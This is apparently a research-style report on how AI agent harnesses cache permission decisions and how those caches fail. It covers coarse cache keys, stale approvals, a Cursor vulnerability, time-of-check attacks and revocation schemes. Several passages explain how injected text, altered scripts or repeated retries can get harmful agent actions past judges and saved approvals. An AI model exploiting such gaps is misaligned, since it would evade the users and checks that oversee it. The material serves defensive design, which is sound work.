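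AgentScope, a framework for building agents, suggests rules each time it asks the user for permission. If the user accepts one, the framework stores it and handles identical calls without asking. A tool can also mark some permission questions as safety questions, which allow rules can't suppress. Saved approvals therefore can't cover calls that the tool's programmer recognised as dangerous.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system in which the user can write a permission in her own words, such as access to her July calendar. A language model drafts the formal permission, and she can correct it before it takes effect. This takes more effort than accepting a rule suggested from the agent's request, but it lets her start from what she wants to allow.

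### How long approvals last and what they cover

| System | What a lasting "yes" covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, shell commands | commands that match the pattern in the prompt, anywhere in the repository | until someone removes the rule |
| Claude Code, web requests | one web domain | until someone removes the rule |
| Claude Code, file edits | further edits | until the session ends |
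| AgentScope | calls that match the accepted rule | as long as the rule is stored |
| Azure SRE Agent, conversation rules | the tools that the user allowed | one conversation |

The file-edit approval ends at roughly the same time as the work that prompted it, but the shell-command approval applies to every later session in the repository. This includes sessions in subfolders and in worktrees, which are extra working copies of the same repository.

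To withdraw a saved approval in Claude Code, the developer opens a list that shows every rule and the file it came from. The removal takes effect from the agent's next tool call. Sharma and Grossman warn that removing one permission may not end access if another overlaps it. In their calendar example, access to October can remain after the user deletes the October permission, because a second permission also covers that month.

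A user can also save an approval by accident. In older versions of Claude Code, if a user typed a comment on a file-edit prompt and pressed Shift+Tab, the program discarded the comment and approved edits for the rest of the session. According to Anthropic, Shift+Tab now closes the comment field without answering the prompt.

#### Saving "yes" but not "no"

When Claude Code asks for permission to run `npm test`, users can save an approval but not a refusal. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study modelled on the permission options in OpenAI's custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users configure. At the time, custom GPT users could likewise choose "always share" but not "never share".

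The gap matters if an agent keeps proposing something harmful. Suppose it makes the same harmful call ten times, and the user has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it each time she is asked. If the harness stores her approvals, assume that any mistaken approval also covers the remaining calls.

| Answers the harness stores | Harmful calls allowed, on average | Chance that at least one is allowed |
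|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 of 10 | 65% |
| Both "yes" and "no" | 1.0 of 10 | 10% |
| Only "yes" | 4.1 of 10 | 65% |

If the harness saves only approvals, the agent can try again after each refusal, and the user's first mistaken approval lets through every later call it covers. Claude Code users can prevent this by writing a deny rule, but that takes more work than saving an approval.

### Approval fatigue

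Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to tianpan.co (2026), and has named approval fatigue as a consequence. The approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a careful user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. A better measure of carelessness is how often users approve requests they should refuse.

The results on that measure are poor but vary a lot. Anthropic's professional testers approved nearly nine in ten of the dangerous commands, while people who judged every action in Yan's simulated day approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the user's request.

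In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people how they handle permission prompts. Only three said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. The sample is tiny, but the result is worrying because it suggests that people often grant lasting permission when they are paying little attention.

There is less evidence about how habits change with experience. The testers became less careful within a session. Wu and colleagues found that people who knew AI better and used it more were more willing to share data with an agent, but the study compared different people at one time, and enthusiasts may have been less cautious from the start. Salerno and colleagues found that how closely practitioners watched an agent depended on how much they trusted it, how risky the task felt, and how tired or rushed they were. If trust grows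 with each uneventful week, their attention would probably fall, but neither study followed the same people long enough to show this.

### Does a first answer predict later ones?

Reusing a saved approval assumes that the user would give the same answer again. Phones reused approvals long before agents did. They typically prompt the user when an app first requests something such as the user's location, then reuse the answer. *How to Ask For Permission*, by Felt, Egelman and colleagues, proposed guidelines for choosing how a platform should obtain each permission, and a preliminary evaluation suggested that phones could show fewer warnings.

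Wijesekera and colleagues' 2015 field study of Android phones examined whether apps used permissions in ways that fitted the context. Yan cites it as evidence that whether people find an action acceptable can depend on its context. For example, a user may want a map app to read her location while she is following a route but not while the app is closed, yet a single saved answer covers both. Agents make the problem harder because a phone app usually requests a handful of resources, while an agent, as Wu and colleagues point out, may need data that nobody could have named beforehand.

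#### Predicting data-sharing choices

Wu and colleagues recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant. Each participant answered 20 requests to share personal data with a tool, choosing "always", "yes, but ask next time", "no, but ask next time" or "never" for each. Five of the requests also included data that the task didn't need.

The participants' answers depended on the subject and the tool. "Always share" made up 55.6% of answers about entertainment but 22.2% of those about finance. Within travel, people chose it 43.9% of the time for a calendar and 17.8% for a cloud drive, which held documents such as passport scans. A saved approval for "travel data" would therefore have been too broad for many participants.

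Participants also gave some lasting approvals by mistake. When they believed that unnecessary data was necessary, they shared it in about 78% of cases and chose "always share" in 30.2%. If an assistant stored those "always share" answers, it would keep sharing unnecessary data in later tasks.

The researchers then built a program to predict each person's choices. The program gave a language model the person's age group, education, attitudes and earlier answers, along with recommendations based on people who had answered similarly.

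| Information or selection | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| No earlier answers | 66.9% |
| Answers to 1–4 earlier requests | 77.7% |
| All available answers, from 4–16 requests | 85.1% |
| All available answers, only the 25.9% of cases with high confidence | 94.4% |

Even a few earlier answers helped the predictor considerably, but its accuracy without them was low. In the test data, 69.3% of the answers were "always share", so a program that shared everything would have been right more often than the predictor with no history. Such a program would also have shared everything that people wanted to withhold. With all the available answers, the predictor still shared 15.2% of the data that participants had said never to share.

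The averages hide large differences between participants. Every prediction was correct for 12.7% of them, but only 49% were correct for one participant who shared freely in some areas and refused in others.

The test was also easier than real use. It counted only "always" and "never" answers, leaving out answers from people who wanted to be asked again, which averaged about 55% of the total. Each participant also answered everything in one session of about 18 minutes, so the study shows that answers to some requests help predict answers to others given at nearly the same time, but not whether a person would answer the same request the same way a month later.

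When requests included unnecessary data, the share of participants who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8%. This suggests that someone who saves an approval before the agent's first obvious mistake might not save it afterwards.

#### Turning one decision into a broader rule

Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built Janus, a platform for comparing ways to involve users in permission decisions. According to Zhou and Zhang, Janus first applies the stored rules, then passes any call the rules don't approve to a permission assistant, which can consult the user. Brigham and colleagues tested six such assistants in three scenarios with three simulated users.

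Asking the user could significantly improve privacy and security, and help from a model could reduce the mental effort of answering. No assistant was best in every scenario. One assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule, and Yan reports that in the simulations such a rule might suit one case but not a later one.

In an example from the paper, someone emails to ask for the details of a family reunion, and only the user knows whether the sender is a relative. If she approves, the assistant could save a rule for that sender, for all requests about the reunion, or for family matters in general. The assistant can't tell from her "yes" which she meant, and either of the broader rules could let a stranger get the family's information.

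Researchers can compare many designs cheaply with simulated users. But they also decide how those users tire, so the results show how well each assistant works under that kind of fatigue, not how quickly real people tire.

### Rules about consequences

Standing rules like those in Yan's experiment replace many saved answers with one decision about a kind of consequence. Participants often chose "ask" even where a fixed answer would have worked. Every attempt to read private information during the simulated day went beyond the user's request, so "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with what the user wanted done. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was reasonable because they didn't know what requests were coming, but they later approved about two thirds of these reads.

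Such rules also need software that recognises each tool's consequences. Yan built a program that uses a language model to label each tool from its name, its description and the inputs it accepts. In a simulation of "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked, and it wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced the misses to 11%, but needless interruptions or blocks then affected 7% of the other tools. The program also labelled difficult tools inconsistently. Over ten runs, it gave five of ten such tools differing labels for what they do. The participants' results don't include these errors, because Yan labelled the tools in the experiment by hand.

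### Fewer questions or fresher answers

The main argument for saving approvals is that people who face fewer questions may answer the remaining ones more carefully. The professional testers fit this pattern, since they rejected fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated. But in Yan's results, the group with standing rules received fewer questions and still approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% for people who judged every action.

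Part of that gap could be a selection effect, because people who chose "never" weren't asked about those actions, so they aren't counted in the 66.8%. But across all rules, 60.4% of excessive actions still went ahead in the group with rules. Perhaps people relaxed because they believed their rules already protected them, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this. Asking fewer questions may help when there are dozens, as in a long coding session, but do little when there are eighteen.

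The main argument against saving approvals is that they stay in effect after the situation has changed. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposals and five commercial agents. According to Yan, the review found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a message that the user has approved but the agent hasn't sent. If the recipient's contact details change in the meantime, the approval may no longer be valid.

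Narrower rules reduce this problem without requiring a prompt for every action. Yan suggests that after a user approves several messages to the same person, the software could offer a rule for that person and keep prompting for new recipients. Li and colleagues' system, Conleash, reuses an approval only while the tool and its arguments stay within set limits. All 16 participants in their study said that when Conleash prompted them for approval, they would trust it over a model such as Claude Code's auto mode. They were stating a preference, however, and most of them had admitted to dismissing prompts with "Always Allow".

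Whether to save an approval depends on how often the action recurs as well as how much harm it could do. The agent may run `npm test` dozens of times a day, so a saved approval spares the developer many questions, and a sandbox can limit the damage if a test is malicious. She might run `npm publish` only once a month. Saving that approval would spare her about a dozen questions a year but let the agent release a library she hadn't checked, so she should answer each time.

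## How a cached decision becomes unsafe

The harness skips a check whenever it reuses a decision. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that designers should be sceptical of any proposal to gain speed by remembering the result of an authority check, and that if authority changes, the system must systematically update its remembered results. That is manageable when authority changes only when somebody edits a list of authorised users. But an agent's permission may also depend on the contents of a file, the user's latest message or a model's interpretation of both, and usually nothing notifies the cache when one of these changes.

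Suppose a check at time s gives request x the answer J(x), and the harness reuses that answer for request y at a later time t. Write Dₛ(x) for the decision that x ought to get at time s. The reused answer is right if

J(x) = Dₛ(x) = Dₛ(y) = Dₜ(y)

| Equality | What it requires | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| J(x) = Dₛ(x) | the original check was right | misleading input, or a random error |
| Dₛ(x) = Dₛ(y) | both requests deserve the same decision | a cache key that is too coarse |
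| Dₛ(y) = Dₜ(y) | nothing relevant has changed since the check | a stale decision |

### Cache keys that are too coarse

AgentBouncer's inherited allows, which extend one decision to everything below a folder, sometimes covered too much. In one of Joos and Pradel's test runs, a harmless search command read `/sys/devices/system/cpu/online`, which lists the active processors. The judge allowed the read and extended the allow to reading anything in `/sys`, which holds hardware information and kernel settings on Linux. Later in the run, a malicious tool read a kernel setting, `/sys/kernel/kexec_crash_size`, and AgentBouncer applied the inherited allow without calling the judge.

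The judge could have chosen any of four folders: `/sys/devices/system/cpu`, `/sys/devices/system`, `/sys/devices` or `/sys`. Only `/sys` contains the kernel setting, so any narrower choice would have sent the malicious read to the judge.

The attack did little harm. The setting shows only how much memory is reserved for use after a crash, and the judge allowed the read when the same attack arrived by other routes, so the cache may not have changed the outcome. Overall, wrongly reused decisions contributed to 2 of the 36 successful attacks, or 0.6% of the 340 attempted. That figure is reassuring about ordinary attacks, but the attack goals came from an existing collection of risky programs and didn't target the cache. The runs were also short. A longer session would accumulate more inherited allows, and each one adds to what the agent can do without a fresh check.

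#### One policy for several methods

Web services have the same problem. API Gateway, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), receives requests for a customer's web service and calls the customer's own function to decide whether to accept them. The function returns a policy, which the gateway can cache. The cache key is often just the token that identifies the caller, so it doesn't include what the caller is requesting. AWS's *Configure an API Gateway Lambda authorizer* therefore tells customers who turn on caching that the policy must apply to all the service's methods, such as reading an order or deleting one.

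Suppose a caller first reads an order, then tries to delete it while the first answer is still in the cache.

| What the function returned for the read | What happens to the deletion |
|---|---|
| A policy that allows only this read | the gateway refuses it, even if the caller may delete orders |
| A policy that allows everything | the gateway accepts it, even if the caller may only read |
| A policy that lists everything this caller may do | the gateway decides correctly until the caller's permissions change |

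For gateways that refuse legitimate calls, an AWS support page suggests returning a wildcard that covers all resources. This stops the errors, but if the customer changes nothing else, a caller who should only be able to read can also delete, and no error message reveals it. According to AWS's *Use API Gateway Lambda authorizers*, the gateway builds the cache key from all the request details the customer selects, so the key can also include the path and method.

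A wildcard also covers methods that don't exist yet. A policy that allows everything is harmless while the service offers only reads, but it will also permit deletion if a programmer adds a delete method next month. AWS therefore reminds customers who use caching to update the policy when they add a method. In some versions of the AWS service, the function can return a yes or no instead of a policy, and AWS advises particular care about caching these answers when a service has several routes.

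#### Credentials that leave out the conditions

A credential can also act as a stored decision, because the service that receives it relies on an earlier grant. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, but then issues a credential that lets the agent send mail without restricting it to that summary or that recipient. If the agent tries to send the summary to Bob, the mail service can verify that the credential is genuine and still accept a message that the user never authorised.

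#### Approvals that survived a change

MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) describes a fault of this kind in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. MITRE, a non-profit organisation, runs the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which lists this one as CVE-2025-54136. Cursor asked users to approve each tool server defined in a project's configuration. Versions before 1.3 kept that approval in force when somebody changed the definition, without asking again. A person who could edit the shared configuration could therefore substitute their own command for something harmless that a colleague had approved.

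The advisory rates the fault's severity as high, at 7.2 out of 10, because it could let an attacker run any code on the user's computer. A US government assessment from 4 August 2025, three days after publication, listed no known exploitation. Cursor fixed the fault in version 1.3.

Linking the approval to the full definition would catch such an edit, but not every change in what a server does. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool can start forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. If the server runs on someone else's computer, its operator can make that change without changing any project file, so the approval would still match.

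### Stale decisions

The Cursor approval could also count as a stale decision, because the definition was harmless when the user approved it. Coarse keys and stale decisions overlap whenever the key omits a detail that can change, such as the contents of a file. But a coarse key can cause an error immediately, even if nothing has changed, as in the `/sys` case. A stale decision was correct for the same request when it was made and became wrong later.

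#### A script that changes after approval

Suppose AgentBouncer's judge lets the developer's agent run `check.sh`, a harmless script in her project. Malicious code then overwrites the script. The next time the agent runs it, the operation and the path are the same as before, so the cache allows it.

Joos and Pradel acknowledge this weakness, but AgentBouncer still checks any new access the altered script would need in order to do harm. In one of their attacks, a later check limited the damage from an earlier allow. The attacker's code read a configuration file and tried to send it to an unrelated host. The judge allowed the read in three of the four attack routes, since reading the file does no harm by itself, but it blocked every attempt to send the contents.

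This protection is weaker if the altered script needs only accesses that the cache already allows. For example, if the script inherits permission to write to the build folder, it could tamper with the finished program without another check. Joos and Pradel also warn that a step may not look unsafe if its effect comes after the agent has finished, as when a later automated build runs the altered code. A harness that caches only the verdict on the `run_shell` call makes no further checks, so the script can do anything the developer's account permits unless a sandbox confines it.

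#### Time of check and time of use

Security engineers call this kind of fault "time of check to time of use". A program checks something, the thing it checked changes, and the program then acts on the old result. This can happen without a cache, because even a fresh check comes slightly before the action, but a cache can make the gap much longer.

| Decision | Longest gap between check and use |
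|---|---|
| Fresh check | until the action begins |
| AgentBouncer's cached verdict | the rest of the task, which takes 108 seconds on average |
| API Gateway, in AWS's example commands | 300 seconds |
| API Gateway, at its longest setting | one hour |
| Shell approval saved in Claude Code | until someone removes it |

A longer gap leaves more time for an accidental change, and an attacker who can influence the timing may simply wait for a useful moment. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, describe how this happened in DSH, a system that holds coding agents' actions for approval. Two sessions were working on the same file. With revision numbers added for illustration, the events were:

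1. The first session proposed a change to revision 7 of the file, and the change waited in a queue.
2. The second session obtained approval for its own change and saved it as revision 8.
3. DSH released the first session's change. It confirmed the requester, the path, the operation and the version of the permissions, all of which still matched.
4. The first session's change overwrote revision 8.

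The approval was valid when DSH recorded it, and nobody had revoked it. But it applied to a change to revision 7, and DSH didn't check whether the file was still at that revision. An ordinary delay between two sessions can produce the same order of events without any malicious text. Zhang and colleagues report one such overwrite in a live run, which shows that the fault occurs but not how often. Comparing revisions just before writing to the file blocked all 160 conflicting overwrites in a separate controlled test.

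A check can also use old information even when no cache stores its result. AgentSentinel, the rival monitor that reviews events after they happen, sometimes judged an event against an outdated tool call. This caused 29 of its 36 mistaken interventions in Joos and Pradel's attack-free runs.

#### When the permission changes

Revocation, the withdrawal of a permission, also makes stored decisions stale. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss what should happen when an owner revokes access to a file that somebody is using. Letting the person finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the file is sensitive, but stopping them at once may badly disrupt their work. With a cached allow, access continues until the entry expires, without anyone having weighed these risks.

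Correcting the stored decision affects only future access. Zhou and Zhang note that a cached result can remain after access to its source is lost. If the agent has already read a customer file into its conversation, a new denial stops it from reading the file again, but the agent still has the text and may include it in a later message.

Some permissions run out through use. If the developer lets an agent buy one software licence, a second purchase is not allowed, even though she has revoked nothing. A cached allow decision for the purchase tool would still permit it.

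#### When the user or the purpose changes

Suppose the developer goes to lunch and a colleague takes over her open session. An approval stored for the session now applies to the colleague, who may have different permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder say that complete mediation requires a reliable way to identify the source of every request. This requirement also applies to requests answered from the cache.

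Zhang and colleagues found a related failure in vLLM, a program that can run one language model for several customers. vLLM stores the results of processing text that the customers' prompts share, to avoid processing it again. When an error occurred while one customer's stored results were loading, the index still listed the missing parts as available. In all ten test runs, a second customer's request then produced a tool call that named the first customer.

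The second customer was correctly logged in and the call had a valid format, so the call would have passed a check of both. The researchers recorded the calls without executing them. This cache held the model's intermediate results, not access decisions, but it failed in the way Saltzer and Schroeder's warning suggests. One component had recorded the failed load, while another still relied on the stored item.

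A change of purpose can be harder to detect because it may appear only in an ordinary message. Halfway through the PATH change, the developer might write, "Leave my shell settings alone and put this in the project's start script instead." If the harness treats her message as part of the same task, an earlier decision to allow access to `~/.bashrc` stays in the cache.

### Decisions made on misleading input

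Sometimes the stored decision was wrong from the start. Injected text can still reach AgentBouncer's judge, for example through the task description. No attack succeeded by any route in 11 of the 17 attack categories, and most of the attacks that did succeed involved accesses that looked harmless on their own.

Once the harness has stored a wrong allow, that decision covers later requests even if somebody deletes the malicious comment from the project and the agent never reads it again. In AgentBouncer, the stored allow lasts until the end of the task. In Claude Code, a wrong approval saved as a rule continues to apply in later sessions, even after the developer has cleaned up the file that misled her.

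Misleading text may also broaden an allow, because AgentBouncer's judge decides on the access and any inherited allow together. Text that leads it to classify one file as safe to change might also lead it to classify the whole folder as safe.

Missing information can make a cached decision unsafe, just as misleading information can. AgentBouncer's judge doesn't receive the text that an agent writes to `~/.bashrc`, and the cache key doesn't include it. If the judge correctly allows a write that adds a harmless line setting PATH, the cache will also allow a later write to the same file by the same method, even if it adds malicious code. Joos and Pradel suggest showing the judge what the agent writes. That would improve the first decision, but the cache would still apply it to different text unless the key also accounted for the text.

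### One cached error or several fresh ones

Caching changes how random errors are distributed as well as how long they last. Suppose an agent makes the same harmful request 20 times, and a judge wrongly allows it 5% of the time, independently on each occasion. With a fresh check each time, the chance of at least one wrong allow is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If the harness instead stores the first answer and reuses it, the chance of any wrong allow is 5%, but if the first answer is wrong, all 20 requests go through. The average number of wrong allows is 20 × 0.05 = 1 in both cases.

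| Harmful requests allowed | 20 fresh checks | One check, then reuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 95% |
| One | 37.7% | 0% |
| Two | 18.9% | 0% |
| 3 to 19 | 7.5% | 0% |
| All 20 | almost 0% | 5% |

Whether caching is better depends on how much each repeated request adds to the harm. If the request would send out a password, the first success does nearly all the damage, so caching reduces the risk from 64% to 5%. If each request transfers $100, the average loss is $100 with or without caching, but with caching that average comes from a 5% chance of losing $2,000. A spending limit or an alert after the first few transfers would reduce that loss, but neither can recover a leaked password.

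#### When errors are correlated

The 64% figure assumes that each fresh check has an independent chance of being wrong. But the same misleading text may cause the judge to make the same mistake every time. If the judge always gives the same answer to the same request, 20 fresh checks are no better or worse than one.

Real judges probably fall between these cases, since Ma and colleagues found that repeated identical queries often, but not always, produced different verdicts. Suppose a judge allows the same 4% of harmful requests every time, and allows each of the others at random about 1% of the time. Its overall error rate is still about 5%.

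| Errors in fresh checks | At least one wrong allow in 20 fresh checks | With one cached check |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 5% |
| Mostly systematic | 22% | 5% |
| Always the same answer | 5% | 5% |

Every row has an average of one wrong allow. The more the errors repeat, the less caching helps against persistent attempts. This comparison assumes the judge receives the same information each time. If later messages expose the deception, a fresh check could correct the error, while a cached allow would repeat it.

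#### Why stored denials matter

The protection against repeated attempts comes entirely from stored denials, for a judge's answers as for a user's. With independent errors, the four possibilities are:

| Answers the harness stores | Chance of at least one wrong allow | Average number allowed, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 1.0 |
| Allows and denials | 5% | 1.0 |
| Only allows | 64% | 7.8 |
| Only denials | 5% | 0.05 |

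Storing only denials is the safest choice against harmful requests, but it saves no time on requests the judge allows, and it blocks legitimate work more often. If the judge wrongly denies a necessary access 1% of the time and the agent needs that access 20 times, the chance that the agent is blocked at some point is 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%. If both approvals and denials are stored, the chance is 1%, because the judge decides only once.

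Stored denials give less protection if the agent varies a detail in the key. If the judge had an independent 5% chance of wrongly allowing each variation, four variations would have a 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% chance of producing at least one wrong allow. A coarser key for denials would cover more of these variations. AgentBouncer's judge can extend an allow to a whole folder, but not a denial. This favours speed and useful work, because a folder-wide denial after one bad request could stop the agent from working in the project folder at all.

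AgentBouncer's wrong denials rarely made harmless tool calls fail. Without an attack, 3.42% of harmless calls had at least one wrong denial, but only about one in thirteen of those calls failed as a result. The most common wrong denial in the attack runs was blocking access to `/etc/passwd`, which commands such as `ls` read to turn user numbers into names. When AgentBouncer blocked it, `ls` still listed the files but showed the numbers.

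## Keeping cached decisions valid

Designers usually accept some reuse of decisions and limit the damage it can do. Making every decision afresh would avoid the dangers of reuse, but it is too slow when a model is the judge.

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry after a fixed time | stale decisions | more checks, and stale uses until the time runs out |
| Clearing the cache when rules change | decisions made under old rules | a burst of fresh checks |
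| Revocation messages | withdrawn permissions | every holder has to receive the message |
| Version numbers | any change that advances the number | the current number must be available at each use |
| Digest of the arguments or content | coarse cache keys and altered content | less reuse |
| Single-use grants | repeated use of one approval | a new approval for each action |
| Fresh check just before the effect | changes between approval and action | a delay before each action |

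If the original decision was wrong, these remedies can limit how often the harness reuses it, but only a better check would have prevented the mistake.

### Choosing a lifetime

Expiry is the simplest remedy because it works even if nobody notices a change. The difficulty is choosing the lifetime, also called the time to live.

Suppose requests for one cache key arrive at random, at an average rate of r per second, and each entry lives for T seconds after the check that created it. During those T seconds, the entry answers rT requests on average. The next request needs a fresh check, which starts a new entry. On average, then, one request in every 1 + rT needs a check, and the reuse rate is

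h = rT / (1 + rT)

Now suppose somebody revokes the permission at a moment unrelated to the requests. An entry exists for T seconds, followed by an average wait of 1/r seconds for the next request. The chance that the revocation finds a live entry is therefore T / (T + 1/r), which also equals h. A live entry has half its lifetime left on average, long enough for rT/2 more requests. The expected number of stale uses is

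S = (rT / 2) × h

With one request every ten seconds on average (r = 0.1), the results are:

| Lifetime | Reuse rate | Fresh checks per hour | Stale uses per revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 23.1% | 277 | 0.03 |
| 30 seconds | 75.0% | 90 | 1.1 |
| 300 seconds | 96.8% | 12 | 14.5 |
| 1 hour | 99.7% | 1 | 179.5 |

Raising the cache lifetime from 30 to 300 seconds saves 78 checks an hour. Raising it again to an hour, the longest setting in AWS's API Gateway, saves only 11 more checks an hour and adds 165 uses of a stale decision after each revocation.

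The best lifetime depends on the costs. If a fresh check costs C, a stale use costs H, and revocations occur at a rate of λ per second, the average cost per second is rC / (1 + rT) + λHS. This is lowest when

T = (√(1 + 2rC / (λH)) − 1) / r

When a model judge takes 3.3 seconds per decision and someone revokes the permission once a day, the best lifetime for a cached decision is about 88 seconds if a stale use is as bad as ten minutes of waiting. The best lifetime drops to about 3 seconds if a stale use is as bad as a day of waiting.

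These figures assume that requests keep arriving at the same rate after the revocation. An attacker who controls the agent can send them much faster, so the number of stale uses could far exceed the average. A cached entry's lifetime also has to run from the original check. If each use renewed it, an entry with a 300-second lifetime that was used every ten seconds would almost never expire.

A cache can keep allows and denials for different lengths of time. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, can ask an outside service for access decisions and cache the answers. By default, it keeps an allow for five minutes and a denial for 30 seconds. At the request rate in the table, a user who has just lost access would still make 14.5 successful requests on average, while one who has just gained it would be refused about once. These defaults are convenient for users, but a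 stale allow usually does more harm than a stale denial.

Short-lived denials are a particular problem with a model judge because its decisions on the same request vary. If each denial expires after 30 seconds, an agent that keeps repeating a harmful request gets about 20 checks in ten minutes, any of which could wrongly allow the request. A harness that uses a model judge should normally keep denials until the task ends.

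### Clearing the cache and sending revocations

When an administrator changes the rules, the harness can discard every decision made under the old ones, as SELinux does. The next request for each key then needs a fresh check. AgentBouncer would need only a few more answers from its judge, but a central service with thousands of clients could receive many requests at once.

Clearing the cache can also fail because of timing. Suppose a check begins under the old rules, the administrator changes them, and the harness clears the cache. If the check finishes afterwards, the harness stores its outdated answer in the empty cache. The harness can prevent this by recording which version of the rules each check used and discarding answers from earlier versions.

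A program may also clear the cache in only some of the situations that require it. Zhang and colleagues tested a proposed fix for vLLM, the program that let one customer's request use another's incompletely loaded data. The fix met two of seven test conditions because it covered requests cancelled directly but not, for example, those the scheduler had interrupted. The researchers' own fix met all seven.

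Clearing the cache after a rule change does not account for other changes, such as an edited script or a new instruction from the user. When one person's permission ends, the system can instead send a revocation message to every component that holds a copy of that permission. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points to the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, a standard for announcing security events so that cooperating services can reduce access. An offline component may miss the message, so stored permissions still need an expiry time.

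### Lessons from processor caches

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares revocation to cache coherence in processors. Each processor core keeps its own copies of data from memory. When one core changes the data, the other copies become stale, and a coherence protocol stops the other cores from using them. Similarly, an agent's credential is a copy of a permission that was valid when the authority issued it.

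The comparison uses a protocol called MESI, after the four states that a copy can be in:

| State in the processor | Equivalent for a permission |
|---|---|
| Modified | the agent may delegate the permission to others |
| Exclusive | one agent holds a credential for a single job |
| Shared | several agents hold the same permission through a role |
| Invalid | the authority has revoked the permission |

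A revocation takes time to reach an agent, which can keep acting on its cached permission until then. Parakhin argues that analyses that treat revocation as instantaneous underestimate the damage. The comparison between agents and processor cores has limits, because the wiring inside a processor carries messages far more dependably than a network does, and because an agent, unlike a core, may choose its operations to cause harm.

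Parakhin simulated four ways of revoking a permission. In the table, v is the number of operations the agent performs per tick (a unit of simulated time), and d is the network delay. The last column gives the results for an agent that updates sales records at 100 operations per tick and loses its permission at the start.

| Strategy | How the agent loses access | Upper limit on unauthorised operations | Simulated result |
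|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | the authority messages every holder and waits for replies | v × d | 500 |
| Lazy | the agent checks with the authority every c ticks | v × (d + c) | 2,400 |
| Lease | the credential expires after T ticks | v × T | 6,000 |
| Execution count | the credential expires after n operations | n | 50 |

The network delay was 5 ticks, the lease lasted 60 ticks and the execution count was 50, so three of the results just reproduce the formulas. All ten runs gave identical numbers because the agent worked at a constant speed. Parakhin also reports an exact match for the lazy strategy, but that prediction uses a delay of 1 tick. With the scenario's listed delay of 5 ticks and a check every 23 ticks, the limit would be 2,800.

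The large gap between the lease and the execution count also depends on the settings, because the revocation came at the start of the lease, the worst possible moment. In a banking scenario with ten slower agents, the revocation came when the lease had only 20 ticks left. There the lease allowed an average of 29.9 unauthorised operations, slightly fewer than the 32.3 under the execution count. Eager revocation allowed the fewest, at 14.9.

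In a third scenario, a monitor revoked access after the agents began behaving abnormally. The lazy strategy did best, allowing 10.8 operations, compared with 16.0 for the execution count and 2,950.8 for the lease. However, the lease could never expire, because it lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation ran for only 300.

An execution count limits how many operations an agent can perform, regardless of its speed. An agent making 10,000 calls per second could make 600,000 during a 60-second lease, but a count of 50 would stop it after 50. The drawback is that the agent needs one renewal for every n operations, which is 2% of operations when n is 50 and 10% when n is 10.

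For a slow agent, a time limit works better. An agent that makes one call an hour could keep using a revoked permission for two days before reaching a count of 50. A credential with both limits allows at most

min(n, v × T)

unauthorised operations. Something outside the agent has to keep the count, since a hijacked agent could ignore its own.

A simulation like this can check the arithmetic and compare chosen settings, but it can't measure how often real messages go missing, how quickly real agents act or how much harm they do. The scenarios had at most ten agents and no attacker trying to exploit the limits. Parakhin acknowledges that a hostile agent could use its remaining operations for the most damaging actions, and a single operation may be enough to delete a production database.

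### Version numbers

Instead of finding every copy of an old decision, a system can make old copies unusable by numbering them. Shajari's design gives each agent an "authority epoch", a number that increases whenever the agent's overall permissions change. Every approval includes the epoch in which the system granted it. In one example, a trading agent's order waits in a queue:

1. The system approves the order under epoch 41.
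2. New evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, and the epoch becomes 42.
3. The program that submits queued orders compares the two numbers and rejects this one.
4. If the policy permits another attempt, the order goes through the whole approval process again under epoch 42.

Nobody edited a rule in this example, so clearing the cache after rule changes wouldn't have stopped the order. The epoch comparison also works when nobody knows where all the copies are.

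Epoch numbers never decrease. In one of Shajari's tests, unusual market conditions reduced an agent's order limit from $10,000 to $1,000 and advanced the epoch from 1 to 2. When conditions returned to normal, the system restored the old limit under epoch 3, so approvals from epoch 1 stayed invalid.

In the prototype, a single epoch covers all of an agent's permissions, so lowering the agent's trading limit also cancels its pending approvals for unrelated actions. A separate epoch for each kind of action would avoid this but require more bookkeeping.

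An approval can also become invalid while the agent's general permissions stay the same. Suppose the agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and the compliance department has given an $8,000 order the clearance it needs. If the department withdraws that clearance, neither the limit nor the epoch changes. Shajari proposes a second number for such cases, but the prototype doesn't include it.

After the epoch had advanced to 2, the prototype rejected an action approved under epoch 1, and the simulated broker received no call. In a control test, changing a dashboard's colour theme left the epoch unchanged, so an existing approval still worked. These tests show that the mechanism works on one machine, but they didn't involve a real broker or queue.

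Comparing two numbers already in memory took about 0.08 microseconds, but the program also has to obtain the current epoch, and a cached copy can become stale. Shajari therefore requires the program to refuse the action, or have it approved again, when it can't confirm that its value is recent enough. The system also has to detect a change before it can advance the epoch, so an edit to `check.sh` would not advance it unless something monitored the file.

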